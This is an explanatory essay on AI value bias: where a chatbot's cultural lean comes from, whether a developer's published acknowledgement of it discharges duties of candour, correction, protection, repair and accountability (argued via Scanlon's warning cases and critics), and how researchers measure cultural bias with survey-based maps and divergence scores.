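# Does acknowledging an AI model's value bias discharge any responsibility for it?

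## What value bias is, and which duties it raises

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are computer programs that produce text. When people ask a chatbot what they should do, its answer conveys values as well as information, and those values can be closer to those of some societies than others. Developers sometimes acknowledge this openly. Whether doing so relieves them of any responsibility is an ethical question, and partly a legal one.

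Suppose a woman in Jakarta, the eldest of three children, has a job offer in another city, but her parents want her to stay and help pay for her brother's schooling. She describes the quarrel to a chatbot and asks what to do. It replies kindly and fluently, first telling her that the decision is hers, then suggesting wording for setting boundaries and treating her parents' wishes as a pressure to manage. Nothing in the reply is false, but it assumes that individual choice comes first. An aunt might well have started with what the household needs and who should sit down together to settle it. The developer's website has a help page with a note that the model leans Western, but the woman has never seen it.

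She is fictional, but OpenAI's *Is ChatGPT biased?* does describe the model as "skewed towards Western views". The advice is plausible too. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put personal dilemmas to three models and found their advice more individualist, on average, than surveys in the users' countries would predict. Indonesia was not among the ten countries, though, and for Japan the advice was less individualist than the surveys would predict. In *Pancasila-Dilemmas*, Supryadi, Irfan and colleagues (2026) did test models on Indonesian dilemmas, but they scored how often a model picked the same option as Indonesians, which doesn't show in which direction the models' choices differed. So the Jakarta answer is only a likely illustration.

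### What counts as value bias

Value bias is a consistent tendency of a model's outputs toward the values of some groups or cultures over others. The tendency has to show up across many questions, since a model that gave the woman one individualist answer might have advised her neighbour to put the family first. The definition concerns outputs, so it applies whether or not a model believes anything. It covers only values, so it excludes gaps in quality. A model that writes clumsy Indonesian serves its Indonesian users badly, but that is a different fault, even if the two often occur together. The definition also excludes a chatbot's habit of agreeing with whoever is using it, because that habit favours no particular group.

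"Western" and "Indonesian" describe only roughly what people think. Supryadi and colleagues had five Indonesians answer each of their 1,834 questions, and the five agreed only slightly more than would be expected by chance (a kappa score of 0.17 to 0.19, where 0 means chance and 1 means full agreement). Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, surveyed more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and found that their estimate of a culture's values shifted when they narrowed the sample to some of its subgroups. Plenty of women in Jakarta may want exactly the answer the chatbot gave. This does not refute the charge of value bias, which is that the model's advice clusters at one end of the range of answers people themselves give.

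### How values get into a model

Values can enter an AI model at three stages. The developer first trains the model on a very large body of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model predicts the next word well. Further training, called post-training, turns this text predictor into an assistant. Then the developer, and often another company, adds written instructions.

Some places and languages supply much more of the training text than others. Yao and colleagues, summarising earlier research, link this imbalance to the Western or English-speaking lean that many studies report. Such a lean can arise without bad intent. If most of the writing about family quarrels comes from societies where people expect adults to decide for themselves, a model is more likely to give advice that reflects that expectation.

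Post-training usually starts with fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Then people or another AI model compare answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) traced how each step changes a model's values. They trained small open models, saved copies along the way, and asked the copies 550 questions on contested topics. A separate model judged whether each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. Most of the change came early in fine-tuning. When one model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an older OpenAI model, its probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and got close to its peak within the first tenth of the training. The same model was also trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks meant to teach instruction-following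 in general, with no connection to immigration policy. That version's probability of a neutral answer barely changed, but its probability of an answer supporting immigration rose by 0.15.

Feedback changed the model's values less than one might expect, because the answers that raters preferred and rejected in standard datasets expressed nearly the same values. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that feedback rarely realigns a model's values. That seems slightly too strong for their own numbers, since two of the three feedback methods raised support on climate change by 0.20 and 0.27, more than Alpaca had moved the model on immigration. When they built comparisons between answers that differed sharply in values, feedback did reshape the model. They did not study the first round of training, so it remains open how much a model already leans before post-training starts.

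Training on unbalanced examples can also produce a model that is more unbalanced than the examples. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took US survey questions on which the majorities of two groups disagree, such as Democrats and Republicans, and built eleven training sets in which one group's answer made up from 0% to 100% of the examples. Among the model's answers that matched either majority, they then measured the share that matched the first group's. If 70% of the examples are Democratic and the model sides with Democrats 85% of the time, training has amplified the imbalance by 15 points. All three models showed this amplification on the questions covered in training, and a smaller shift in the same direction on other questions. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers were close to the proportions in the data again.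 The study used small models and American opinions, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to a commercial chatbot and a family in Jakarta.

Human preferences remain part of the process even when an AI model makes the comparisons. OpenAI built a model to rank answers by the company's written rules, and warned that the model's earlier training on human-preference data had probably influenced how it applied those rules.

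Finally, value bias can enter through written rules. Some rules shape training. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the character and values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and they give the document "a crucial role" in training. Other rules reach the model during use through a system prompt, a block of instructions placed before the user's question. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a since-replaced version of its published behaviour rules, ranks OpenAI's instructions above those of the deployer, the business that builds a service on the model, and the deployer's above the user's. OpenAI notes that users may not be aware of the instructions that outrank their own. An Indonesian counselling service could tell the model to give parents' wishes more weight, and another service could tell it to encourage independence, but the woman would see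 only the advice.

### Chosen bias and inherited bias

A developer chooses a bias when it decides that the model should favour certain values and trains or instructs it accordingly. Askell and colleagues want Claude to respect the user's right to make decisions "within their own life and purview". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI's current rules make human agency a core value, which means strengthening people's ability to choose and act for themselves. Neither rule puts the individual above the family, since a woman who stays home for her brother's sake is also making a decision about her own life. OpenAI's rules also include attention to relevant social norms. Still, respect for the user's choice could easily become advice to choose for oneself. Jeripity Venkata thinks Claude's individualist scores fit Anthropic's stated commitment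 to autonomy. But OpenAI's GPT-5.4, trained under different rules, scored almost the same, so Anthropic's rules can hardly be the whole explanation.

Inherited bias comes from the materials used to build a model. OpenAI states in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction", and its *Intellectual freedom by design* extends the aim of objectivity to competing cultural viewpoints. If those are its aims, OpenAI found the Western skew in its model and did not put it there on purpose. A bias can also pass from one model to another. The neutral manner learned from WildChat probably comes from GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model whose answers fill the dataset. Liu and colleagues found that small models trained on a larger model's answers took on its political leaning even when the training material contained no explicit opinion questions.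 A company that builds on another company's model, or on its output, may therefore inherit values that neither company chose.

A developer can defend a chosen bias on its merits, for example by explaining why people should run their own lives. If the bias was inherited, the developer can only explain how it got into the model and why it is still there.

Knowing about a bias blurs the line, however. Askell and colleagues write, in discussing Claude's personality, that once a company decides to create such a model, "even inaction is a kind of action". The same reasoning applies to cultural bias. A developer that finds a Western skew and releases the model anyway has made a decision about the skew, perhaps a defensible one, and if it publishes an acknowledgement, it can no longer claim that it did not know.

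### Where an acknowledgement can appear

An acknowledgement is any statement by a developer, or by the model itself, that the model has a value bias. A generic acknowledgement warns that the model may be biased without saying in which direction. A directional one states the direction, as OpenAI's help page does. A generic warning would not tell the woman in Jakarta which way to adjust the advice, while a directional one would at least let her ask how the matter looks to someone who puts the family first.

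Help pages mostly reach people who go looking for them. A model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's uses, tests and limits, is most useful to engineers and deployers. A system card does the same for a whole product built on the model, and Askell and colleagues promise to be open in Anthropic's system cards about how Claude's behaviour departs from the company's intentions. Published behaviour rules can also contain admissions. OpenAI conceded in its 2025 rules that its models "do not yet fully reflect" them. All of these documents are outside the conversation. A banner in the product would be on the woman's screen while she typed, and a caveat from the model would appear in the advice, perhaps as a note that families in other places would weigh the matter differently.

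Where the acknowledgement appears also determines who misses it. Her parents and her brother have a lot at stake in the answer, but they never open the chatbot, so neither a banner nor a help page reaches them. They are third parties, people whom a model's output affects although they do not use the model.

### Five duties

A developer can be responsible for a value bias in several senses. Five duties cover most of them, and a developer can meet one duty while neglecting another.

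The duty to be candid requires the developer to tell people what it knows about the model's leanings, in a form they can find and understand. The developer owes this to deployers as well as users, since a counselling service in Jakarta, for example, needs the information before it builds anything on the model.

The duty to reduce the bias requires correction, meaning a change to the model or product that makes the bias or its effects smaller, rather than a statement about the bias. A developer could make such a change without being candid about the bias.

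Some bias will remain after every reasonable correction and can still do damage, so there is a separate duty to protect people from its effects. The chatbot might ask the woman what her family expects before it advises her, or describe the choice from more than one side. Her parents also have a claim to protection, although they will not see any message addressed to users.

The duty to repair concerns harm already done. If the woman breaks with her family relying on one-sided advice and later regrets it, does the developer owe her anything? Such harm is hard to trace to the advice, because she also had her own reasons and probably other advisers. This makes it harder to prove a claim and to set an amount, but it does not by itself show that nobody owes her anything.

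Finally, a developer has a duty to answer for its choices by explaining its reasons to the people affected, hearing their objections, and accepting criticism or sanction if the reasons are inadequate. This requires more than candour, because a company can accurately state that its model favours Western values without ever explaining why it released the model in Indonesia with that bias, or what it considered doing first.

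A developer discharges a duty by doing what it requires, and then owes nothing more under it. In the Jakarta case, the developer acknowledged the bias in a single sentence on a help page that the woman did not read. The sentence is true, as far as anyone can tell. The question is which of the five duties a sentence like that discharges, and whether a better sentence in a better place would discharge more.

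## When a warning relieves the person who gives it

OpenAI's sentence about Western views is a kind of warning, and moral philosophers have argued since the 1980s about what a warning does for the person who gives it. Much of that argument concerns a case that the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon invented in *The Significance of Choice* (1986). Town officials must dig up and move hazardous waste from an illegal dump near some houses before it seeps into the water supply. They fence the dump and the new site, wet the waste down, cover the trucks and do the work when few people are about. Some of the chemical still escapes, enough to damage the lungs of anyone outdoors who is sensitive to it. So the officials also tell everyone to stay inside, using newspapers, mailings, signs, radio, television and sound trucks.

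Three residents come to harm anyway. One man never hears about the danger and goes for his usual walk. A woman hears the warnings, gets curious, sneaks past the guards and climbs the fence. Another man hears the warnings, forgets them, and is exercising in his yard when the trucks go by. Scanlon stipulates that the officials did all that anyone could reasonably expect, so in that sense none of the three can complain. He asks how much of this result is due to the warning.

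### Giving up a complaint, or having had a fair chance

Many people's first thought is that the woman gave up her right to complain when she climbed the fence, because she knew about the danger and could have stayed at home. Scanlon calls this the Forfeiture View. It would suit a developer, because once users knew about a model's value bias, they alone would be responsible for anything that followed from using the model.

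Scanlon rejects the principle that a warning cancels every complaint against the person who gives it. As a contractualist, he tests a moral principle by asking whether anyone affected could reasonably reject it. People know that they sometimes choose badly, even when they can see that they are doing so, and they can reasonably want some protection against their own mistakes, which this principle would not give them.

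Under his alternative, the Value of Choice account, whether the officials did enough depends on how good a choice they gave people. We usually want what happens to us to depend on our choices, because that tends to get us what we want, because some results (such as a present for a spouse) mean more if we chose them, and because it can be humiliating when others choose for us. But nobody wants an opportunity to breathe toxic dust, so the warning is useful here only because, like the fence, it makes injury less likely. If all the precautions together put the woman in as good a position as she could ask for, the officials did enough, whether or not she consciously decided to take the risk. Scanlon can therefore treat the man who forgot in the same way, although the man never decided anything.

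Olsaretti (2013) points out in *Scanlon on Responsibility and the Value of Choice* that, in Scanlon's account, the value of choice explains both why people should get certain opportunities and why others may then leave them to bear the burdens that come with those opportunities. A developer that wants to leave people with those burdens must therefore have properly provided the opportunities first.

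Scanlon also explains why forfeiture is so tempting. A person's choice is usually the last thing to happen before the harm, so it stands out, while the conditions that made it a fair choice are easy to overlook. In the Jakarta case, the woman's decision to follow the chatbot's advice is easier to see than the training text, the post-training or the decision to put the acknowledgement on a help page.

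In a later essay, *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, Scanlon (2013) describes someone rushing to finish a project who clicks "Agree" on a screen of terms without reading them, then wonders whether he has given Bill Gates half of his income for life. Scanlon argues that whether the terms bind him depends on whether he had a choice in circumstances where he should reasonably have understood what he was agreeing to. A gym that is closing down may give away the shoes in a member's locker if it sent her notice and she forgot, even though she never decided to part with them. But nobody should expect a software update to contain a gift to Bill Gates, so the person who clicked "Agree" would not be bound by that term. Scanlon adds that some stakes are so high that only a conscious, explicit agreement gives people enough protection. By that standard, a line in a chatbot's terms of use might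 be enough to cover an awkwardly worded email, but it would hardly be enough to cover a tilt in advice about whether to leave one's family.

### When people ignore the warning

The woman who climbed the fence has been a harder case for Scanlon's view than the man who never heard the warning. Voorhoeve (2007), in *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility*, calls her Curious and him Walker, and rewrites the case as a choice between two policies. Under Inform Everyone, a standard warning reaches the whole town. Walker stays home, but the warning makes Curious want to see the site, and she goes there and develops severe, incurable emphysema. Under Vivid Warning, the officials spend more on each leaflet and use images so persuasive that even Curious stays home, but they reach fewer people. Walker is not warned and suffers equally severe damage.

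Voorhoeve expects most people to prefer Inform Everyone, since Curious could have avoided her injury and Walker could not. He argues that Scanlon cannot explain this preference. If a warning matters only as protection, it was worth nothing to Curious, who would have been better off not hearing it. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon answered that people in general have reason to value a warning, even if it did not help this woman. Voorhoeve replies that the officials know beforehand, from similar campaigns, that someone in the town will react as Curious does. Governments use this sort of knowledge when they replace written warnings on cigarette packets with pictures. He sees no reason why the officials should be allowed to ignore it when they judge how well they have protected people.

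He then adds a policy called Low Emissions, in which the officials dig under a cover that reduces the possible injury to a week's cough. The cover costs so much that the warning again fails to reach Walker, but Curious stays at home because there is nothing to see.

| Policy | Walker | Curious |
|---|---|---|
| Inform Everyone | Hears the warning and stays healthy | Hears the warning and gets severe lung disease |
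| Vivid Warning | Hears nothing and gets severe lung disease | Heeds the warning and stays healthy |
| Low Emissions | Hears nothing and coughs for a week | Heeds the warning and stays healthy |

A defender of the Forfeiture View must choose Inform Everyone over Low Emissions, because Curious could not complain of her emphysema but Walker could complain of his cough. Voorhoeve thinks this choice is plainly wrong. He would judge people's options both by what they could achieve with them and by how likely they are to choose well. He still gives priority to harm that people cannot avoid, but thinks a large enough danger of choosing badly can outweigh it.

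For a developer, Low Emissions corresponds to correcting the bias, and the other two policies correspond to acknowledgements of different quality. If Voorhoeve is right, an imperfect correction can be better than an acknowledgement that everybody reads. But his example depends on emphysema being much worse than a cough. A correction that barely reduced the bias and used up the money for telling people about it might well be worse than an acknowledgement.

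In *Reply to Zofia Stemplowska* (2013), Scanlon answers that Voorhoeve has found a problem in how contractualists count risk, but that the account of choice still holds. He now accepts that contractualists should sometimes consider people's prospects beforehand instead of who ends up injured. This helps him with the case of Curious, because a warning improves almost everyone's prospects if nobody can tell who will react badly to it.

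Stemplowska, in *Substantive Responsibility and the Causal Thesis*, finds this too generous to the officials. She considers an imaginary vaccine that works for 95% of people. If nobody can know whom it will fail, a government that gives it to everyone can perhaps say that it protected everyone. If the government knows which 5% it will fail, giving it to them is only a gesture. She thinks many warnings are like this, because we can often predict who will text while driving or drink too much even after a warning. Showing a two-year-old a poisoned biscuit and telling her not to eat it does not protect her. Stemplowska would hold people responsible for harming themselves only if they acted with disregard for the costs they would impose on others. By that standard, the woman in Jakarta would not be responsible, because she only wanted help with a family quarrel. But Stemplowska assumes for the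 sake of argument that outside causes determine everything we do, and readers who reject that assumption can hold people responsible more often.

Developers are less able than the town's officials to claim that they could not have known. A company can count how many users open a help page, and researchers have tested whether warnings change what users do.

Nobody told the woman in Jakarta, so she is in Walker's position, and her case does not depend on who wins the argument about Curious. Walker has no complaint in Scanlon's original case only because the officials could not have made his exposure even less likely "without inordinate expense". OpenAI would need to make the same claim about showing its sentence to the people who ask for advice, but a line of text on a screen costs very little. The company could fairly object that people would learn to ignore permanent banners, but that objection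 is weak against a caveat that appears only when someone asks what to do about her parents.

### Five conditions for a warning to count

Scanlon leaves open what counts as good conditions for choosing, since that varies with the danger. For value bias, the waste case and the arguments over it suggest five conditions. The warning must reach the person, she must understand it, and it must name the danger. She must also have an alternative that isn't too burdensome for her, and whoever gives the warning must have taken reasonable precautions besides giving it.

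OpenAI's sentence never reached the woman in Jakarta, so it could not have warned her. Timing also matters, because the town's warnings concerned one operation that would soon be over, whereas a chatbot's bias persists, and a user may ask about her family a year after dismissing a notice at sign-up. Scanlon is prepared to hold a man responsible for forgetting a warning, but only if the officials had done enough to warn and protect him. When a reminder is easy to send, doing enough probably includes sending one.

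Even if she had read the sentence, she would have needed to work out that "Western views" covers advice about setting boundaries with one's parents. Many readers would think first of elections or foreign policy. She was also upset, and Scanlon lists emotional distress and lack of time among the things that weaken the link between what people choose and what they care about. Someone who understands a general statement about a model may not connect it with a kind and sensible-sounding answer late at night.

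Naming the danger requires specifics. The residents learned what the danger was, where it was and what to do about it. A generic acknowledgement is more like a sign at the edge of town that reads "hazards possible". OpenAI's is much better because it gives a direction, but it leaves out how strong the lean is and which questions it affects, and the direction may not hold for everyone. Jeripity Venkata found a contrary result for Japan, so a Japanese user who knew only that chatbots lean Western might adjust in the wrong direction.

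Slanted advice also affects the judgement that the user needs to allow for the slant, whereas toxic dust does not affect a resident's ability to read a warning sign. Scanlon mentions "bombardment with one-sided information" among the things that can undermine people's freedom to make up their own minds. One answer from a chatbot is hardly a bombardment, though someone who takes all her problems to it may come closer to experiencing one. Telling her that the advice leans one way does not supply what it left out, so she would have to think of her aunt's questions herself. A caveat that included those questions would do more, but it would be closer to a correction than a warning.

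Many philosophers hold people responsible for the results of their risky choices only if they had a reasonable alternative, but the basis for this condition is disputed. In *Risk, Responsibility, and Choice*, Hyams (2019) collects the standard examples that motivate it. Moving is expensive, so a woman stays in a county that has rare earthquakes, and one destroys her home. Other people face a disease that causes blindness or insanity, and the only insurance against it is either unreasonably expensive or partial. It seems wrong to tell any of them that they chose their loss. Hyams rejects the three most plausible justifications for the condition, so it looks as if philosophers added it only to avoid awkward examples.

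He argues against the view that making a risky choice in itself weakens a person's claims on others. Scanlon seems less open to this objection, because he starts from what a choice is worth to the person who has it, and a choice between a danger and something she cannot afford is worth little. Scanlon makes a similar point about poverty. If people's circumstances make it very unlikely that they will try to work their way out, offering them the chance does little to improve their position.

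In Jakarta, this condition is probably the easiest to meet. If the woman knew about the bias, she could ring her aunt or ask the chatbot to argue the family's side. Switching to another company's chatbot might not help, since models from different developers scored similarly in Jeripity Venkata's study. People who have nobody to ask, or whose clinic or employer has replaced its counsellors with a chatbot, are worse placed than she is.

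A warning, however it is worded, cannot replace precautions. The town's officials put up fences and covered the trucks as well as posting signs, and Scanlon's claim that they had done enough refers to all of these measures. Their warning dealt with the danger that remained after they had reduced it. For a chatbot, reasonable precautions might include testing it on family dilemmas from the countries where it is offered, or training it to ask what the family expects before it gives advice. How much a developer must do depends on what works and what it costs. But an acknowledgement can only cover residual bias, the part that remains after reasonable correction, and a developer that has corrected nothing cannot know how large that part is.

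The officials also had an urgent reason to disturb the waste, which someone else had dumped. Scanlon says anyone defending such a policy must show that its goal is important enough to justify creating the risk. A developer can point to real benefits, since plenty of people in Jakarta have no better adviser late at night. It would still have to explain why those benefits required releasing the model there before working on the bias.

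A person may be owed help even after a warning that meets all five conditions. Curious has no complaint that she fell ill, but as Stemplowska points out, she may still have a claim to treatment. Scanlon agrees that climbing the fence does not by itself cost her the right to be rescued. So a developer that gives a good warning might not wrong a user by exposing her to the bias, but could still owe her help afterwards.

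### People the warning never reaches

In the waste case, the officials try to warn everyone who might get hurt. A chatbot can hurt people its developer does not try to warn. If the woman takes the job and stops sending money home, her brother, who has never seen the product, may have to leave school. Neither account of warnings relieves the developer of responsibility to him. He did not knowingly pass up anything, so he has forfeited nothing, and nobody gave him a choice whose value could be assessed. Scanlon's contractualism requires that a policy be justifiable to each person it affects, including him.

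In *Liability and Culpability*, an Oxford thesis on self-defence, Oliver (2018) distinguishes imposing a risk on others from assuming a risk oneself. A well-warned user who takes a chatbot's advice may have assumed a risk to her own life, but she can't assume one on her brother's behalf.

An acknowledgement might still protect him indirectly, because his sister may give his schooling more weight if she knows that the advice leans toward the individual. But that depends entirely on whether she reads the acknowledgement and what she does with it, and he can't influence either.

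Her parents have no right to a decision in their favour, and a friend could have given her the same advice without wronging anybody, so not everything the family loses counts as a wrong. Their complaint, if they have one, is that a popular model may tilt the advice in a very large number of households, always toward the person who is typing, while a friend advises only one. Only a change in the model or the product can help the people on the other side of those quarrels.

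### Knowing about the bias

Ignorance is normally an excuse. Scanlon observes that when we learn someone acted on a mistaken belief, we immediately think differently of the attitude behind the act. A developer that sincerely believed its model was even-handed would have been wrong, but it would not have shown indifference to Indonesians. A developer that has publicly acknowledged the model's bias no longer has that excuse.

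In Oliver's account, people are culpable to the extent that they show too little sensitivity to the moral reasons that should guide their actions. How culpable they are depends on how wrong the act would be, given their beliefs and their evidence, and on whether they would still have intended it if they had cared enough. A developer is therefore open to blame if it knows about the bias and does too little about it. Acknowledging the bias proves that the developer knew, but doesn't add to the blame. A company that had the same test results and kept quiet would be just as insensitive to the bias and would also be deceiving people. A company that never ran the tests because it preferred not to know is also open to blame, since it would have looked if it had cared enough.

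So the argument gives developers a reason to fear acknowledging a bias, but it doesn't justify staying silent. The argument is also limited, because a developer can know about a bias without knowing how to remove it. A developer that has tried to remove it, or can show that every available correction would do more damage, may not be to blame for the bias that remains. That defence weakens with each new model that has the same bias.

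Who is to blame is also a separate question from who should bear the loss. Scanlon discusses laws that penalise anyone who sells adulterated milk, including dairymen who took every care. He thinks such laws are harder to justify, because people are entitled to go into the milk business and run it conscientiously, but he does not rule them out. Similarly, a developer that was honestly ignorant might not be to blame for the woman's estrangement from her family, but that would not settle whether it owes her anything.

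### Passing the warning on to a deployer

Acknowledging a bias to a deployer can move some responsibility to the deployer. In *Private law and the value of choice*, Voyiakis extends Scanlon's approach from public officials to private parties, arguing that private law should make our responsibilities to one another depend on the opportunities we have to affect how things go for us. The moral version of that idea fits the Jakarta counselling service. If the developer gives the service test results on Indonesian family dilemmas and lets it change the model's instructions, the service has a real opportunity to address the bias. If it then launches without trying the model on any local cases, the fault is largely its own.

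The same five conditions apply to this warning. A statement in a model card that outputs "may reflect biases" is too vague for the counselling service to act on. Even a precise statement is not much use if the service's contract forbids it to change the relevant instructions, or if every model it can afford has the same bias. The service cannot retrain the model, so the developer remains responsible for the part of the bias that only retraining would remove.

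The developer's responsibility also doesn't shrink by the amount the deployer takes on, because two parties can both be fully to blame for something that either could have prevented. In *Liberty, Liability, and Contractualism*, Williams (2006) asks how egalitarians, who want people to be free to run their own lives, should decide who bears the consequences. For example, parents may be entitled to choose how many children to have, but it doesn't follow that they alone should bear the costs. Similarly, a developer's freedom to license its model and a deployer's freedom to build on it don't settle who should bear the consequences. The woman still needs someone to tell her about the model's bias, and if the developer has told only the counselling service, that job falls to the service.

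### Declarations in place of action

Sara Ahmed, a scholar of feminism and race, has argued that admissions can do harm by seeming to do a lot. She starts from J. L. Austin's observation that some utterances perform the act they describe, as when saying "I promise" makes a promise. In *Declarations of Whiteness* (2004), she argues that people treat an institution's admission of racism as if it worked this way. The reasoning is that if racists can't see their own racism, an institution that sees its own must already be improving, so admitting the fault comes to count as evidence of having dealt with it. Ahmed calls such admissions non-performative because they don't do what people take them to do. One of the university diversity workers she interviewed told her, about the policies that universities have to write, that "you end up doing the document rather than doing the doing".

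Something similar could easily happen with value bias. A company that publishes its model's bias gains a reputation for honesty, and its critics and staff may then feel that someone is dealing with the problem. Ahmed was writing about racism in institutions, so this is an argument by analogy. It shows how acknowledging a bias could replace correcting it, but not how often that happens.

In *I Was Wrong* (2008), the philosopher Nick Smith describes a "categorical apology", which has about a dozen elements. The offender helps to establish what happened, accepts blame, identifies each harm and the principle it violated, and treats the victim as someone owed an explanation. The offender must also reform and provide redress, so nobody can tell when an apology is made whether it is complete. Smith allows that lesser apologies can have value, provided that nobody mistakes them for categorical ones.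 In its sentence, OpenAI establishes a fact but does not call the skew a wrong, accept blame for it or promise to change anything. However, the company never presented the sentence as an apology.

None of this is a reason for a developer to keep quiet. Candour is a separate duty, owed whatever the developer does next. Officials who built a perfect fence and told nobody what was behind it would have failed the town in a different way. Repair also has to begin with an agreed account of what went wrong, which is one of Smith's requirements for an apology. Ahmed's objection applies when a developer, or its audience, treats that account as the whole repair. One can check for this by asking whether the acknowledgement comes with a measurement of the bias, a plan to reduce it, and a date by which outsiders can see whether it has shrunk. A bare sentence on a help page has none of these. It is still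 better than silence for anyone who finds it, but the woman's parents and brother will be no better off until the product changes.

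## How value bias is measured

To measure how far a model leans and toward whom, researchers usually give it a survey that people in many countries have already answered, then check whose answers are closest to the model's. OpenAI could add a number to its sentence about Western views, or name particular countries and topics, only if these comparisons are reliable enough.

### From survey answers to a distance

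Researchers usually compare a model's answers with those in the World Values Survey, which has asked people about religion, family, politics and trust since 1981. They often combine it with the similar European Values Study. They pick some of the questions and tell the model to answer as an average person would, choosing from the same options people were given. One question asks whether more respect for authority would be good, bad or neither. A model may answer differently the second time, or when a word in the instruction changes, so careful researchers ask many times and in several wordings.

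One way to compare the answers is to place them on the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, which the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel devised to compare societies. The map uses ten questions about happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, political priorities and the qualities children should learn. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which include tolerance, gender equality and protecting the environment. The vertical axis runs from traditional values, which emphasize religion, family and authority, to secular ones.

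To place someone on the map, researchers first standardise each answer by subtracting the average human answer and dividing by the standard deviation, so that a ten-point question doesn't outweigh a three-point one. They then use principal component analysis, a method for summarising many related numbers in a few. It finds two weighted sums of the ten answers, PC1 and PC2, that capture as much as possible of the variation between people. A fixed rescaling turns these into coordinates:

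x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38
y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

A country's position is the average of its people's positions. The model's position is calculated from its answers in the same way, using weights taken from the human data. The bias toward or away from a country is the straight-line distance between the model's position and the country's, d = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²). A model that is 3 units from a country on one axis and 4 on the other is 5 units away.

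The other common measure compares how often the model and people give each answer, without placing them on a map. For a yes-or-no question, researchers can subtract one percentage from the other. For questions with more options, many use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D = Σ p × ln(p/q), where p is the share of the model's answers that pick an option and q is the share of people who pick it. D is zero when the shares match, and it grows quickly when the model often gives an answer that few people give. A simpler alternative, the mean squared difference, compares only the average answers, so it gives the same result for a country where everyone is lukewarm and one where half the people are strongly for something and half strongly against.

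Suppose a researcher asks a model a hundred times whether grown children should decide for themselves where to live, even if their parents object. The model answers yes 70% of the time, compared with 65% of people in country A and 20% in country B. The researcher then rewords the question slightly, and the model answers yes only 50% of the time.

| Wording | Model says yes | Gap to A | Gap to B | D from A | D from B |
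|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 5 points | 50 points | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Reworded | 50% | 15 points | 30 points | 0.047 | 0.22 |

The model is nearer to A under both wordings, so the direction of its bias stays the same, but the size changes. In percentage points, B goes from ten times as far away as A to twice as far. In divergence, it goes from about a hundred times as far to less than five times. The direction would also have changed if a third wording had brought the model below 42.5%, halfway between the two countries, because B would then have been nearer.

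### Five OpenAI models on the map

Much of the later research repeats or criticises *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, a 2023 study by Tao, Viberg and colleagues. Its 2024 version covers five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. The researchers used nearly 400,000 survey responses to place 107 countries and territories on a map of cultural values. They then asked the models the ten survey questions behind the map, in English, with the models set to give their most likely answer. For every model except GPT-3, which OpenAI retired before they could do this, they used ten versions of the instruction, addressing the model as an "average human being", a "typical person", a "world citizen" and so on.

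All five models fell on the self-expression side, closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 0.45 from the Netherlands, but 3.95 from Ghana and 4.10 from Jordan. The models differed on the other axis, where GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o were more secular, GPT-4-turbo was more traditional, and the remaining two were near the world average. So even in this study, "Western" described the models better on the first axis than on the second. Tao and colleagues could not say whether the lean came from the training text, the American developers or the English questions.

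They also tried cultural prompting, which means instructing a model to answer as a person from a named country would. For GPT-4o, this reduced the average distance between the model's answers and each country's from 2.42 to 1.57. It brought GPT-4o closer to 71% of countries, GPT-4 closer to 78%, and GPT-4-turbo closer to 81%. But the results varied widely by country. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, while prompting it to answer as a Finn increased its distance from Finland from 0.20 to 2.43. These models are old, and newer ones need to be tested separately.

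### How much the answers move

Tao and colleagues saw no systematic pattern in the effect of their ten wordings, but the wordings were nearly synonymous. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, changed the format instead. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. Sometimes they listed the options in reverse order, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

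The options a test offers also affect its results. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others when it had to choose between them. Khan and colleagues found much the same when they gave GPT-4o a scale with no midpoint. When they added a midpoint, GPT-4o chose "No preference" in every comparison. This doesn't establish that the bias was absent. For some uses, the forced choice may be the more realistic test, because someone who asks what to do about her parents wants an answer.

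Khan and colleagues also checked whether a model's agreement with a culture on a few matters predicts agreement on others. When they grouped countries by only one or two of six cultural dimensions, the groups matched those based on all six hardly better than chance. This was true of both the human data and the models' answers. A developer that has tested its model's attitudes to authority therefore can't assume that the result applies to its attitudes to saving, ambition or risk. Khan and colleagues don't regard such tests as fundamentally invalid, but they recommend that researchers commit to a method in advance and invite others to try to overturn the results.

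Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the map study with twelve models and measured the noise. For each model and question, they added the spread of answers across repeated runs to the spread across 30 versions of the instruction, then divided the total by the spread between models. The result was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%), meaning that the noise was larger than the typical difference between models. Changing the tone of the instruction from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, as far apart as some countries are. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its original answer in 25 of 29 rewordings, though the spread was only about 1.2 points on a ten-point scale.

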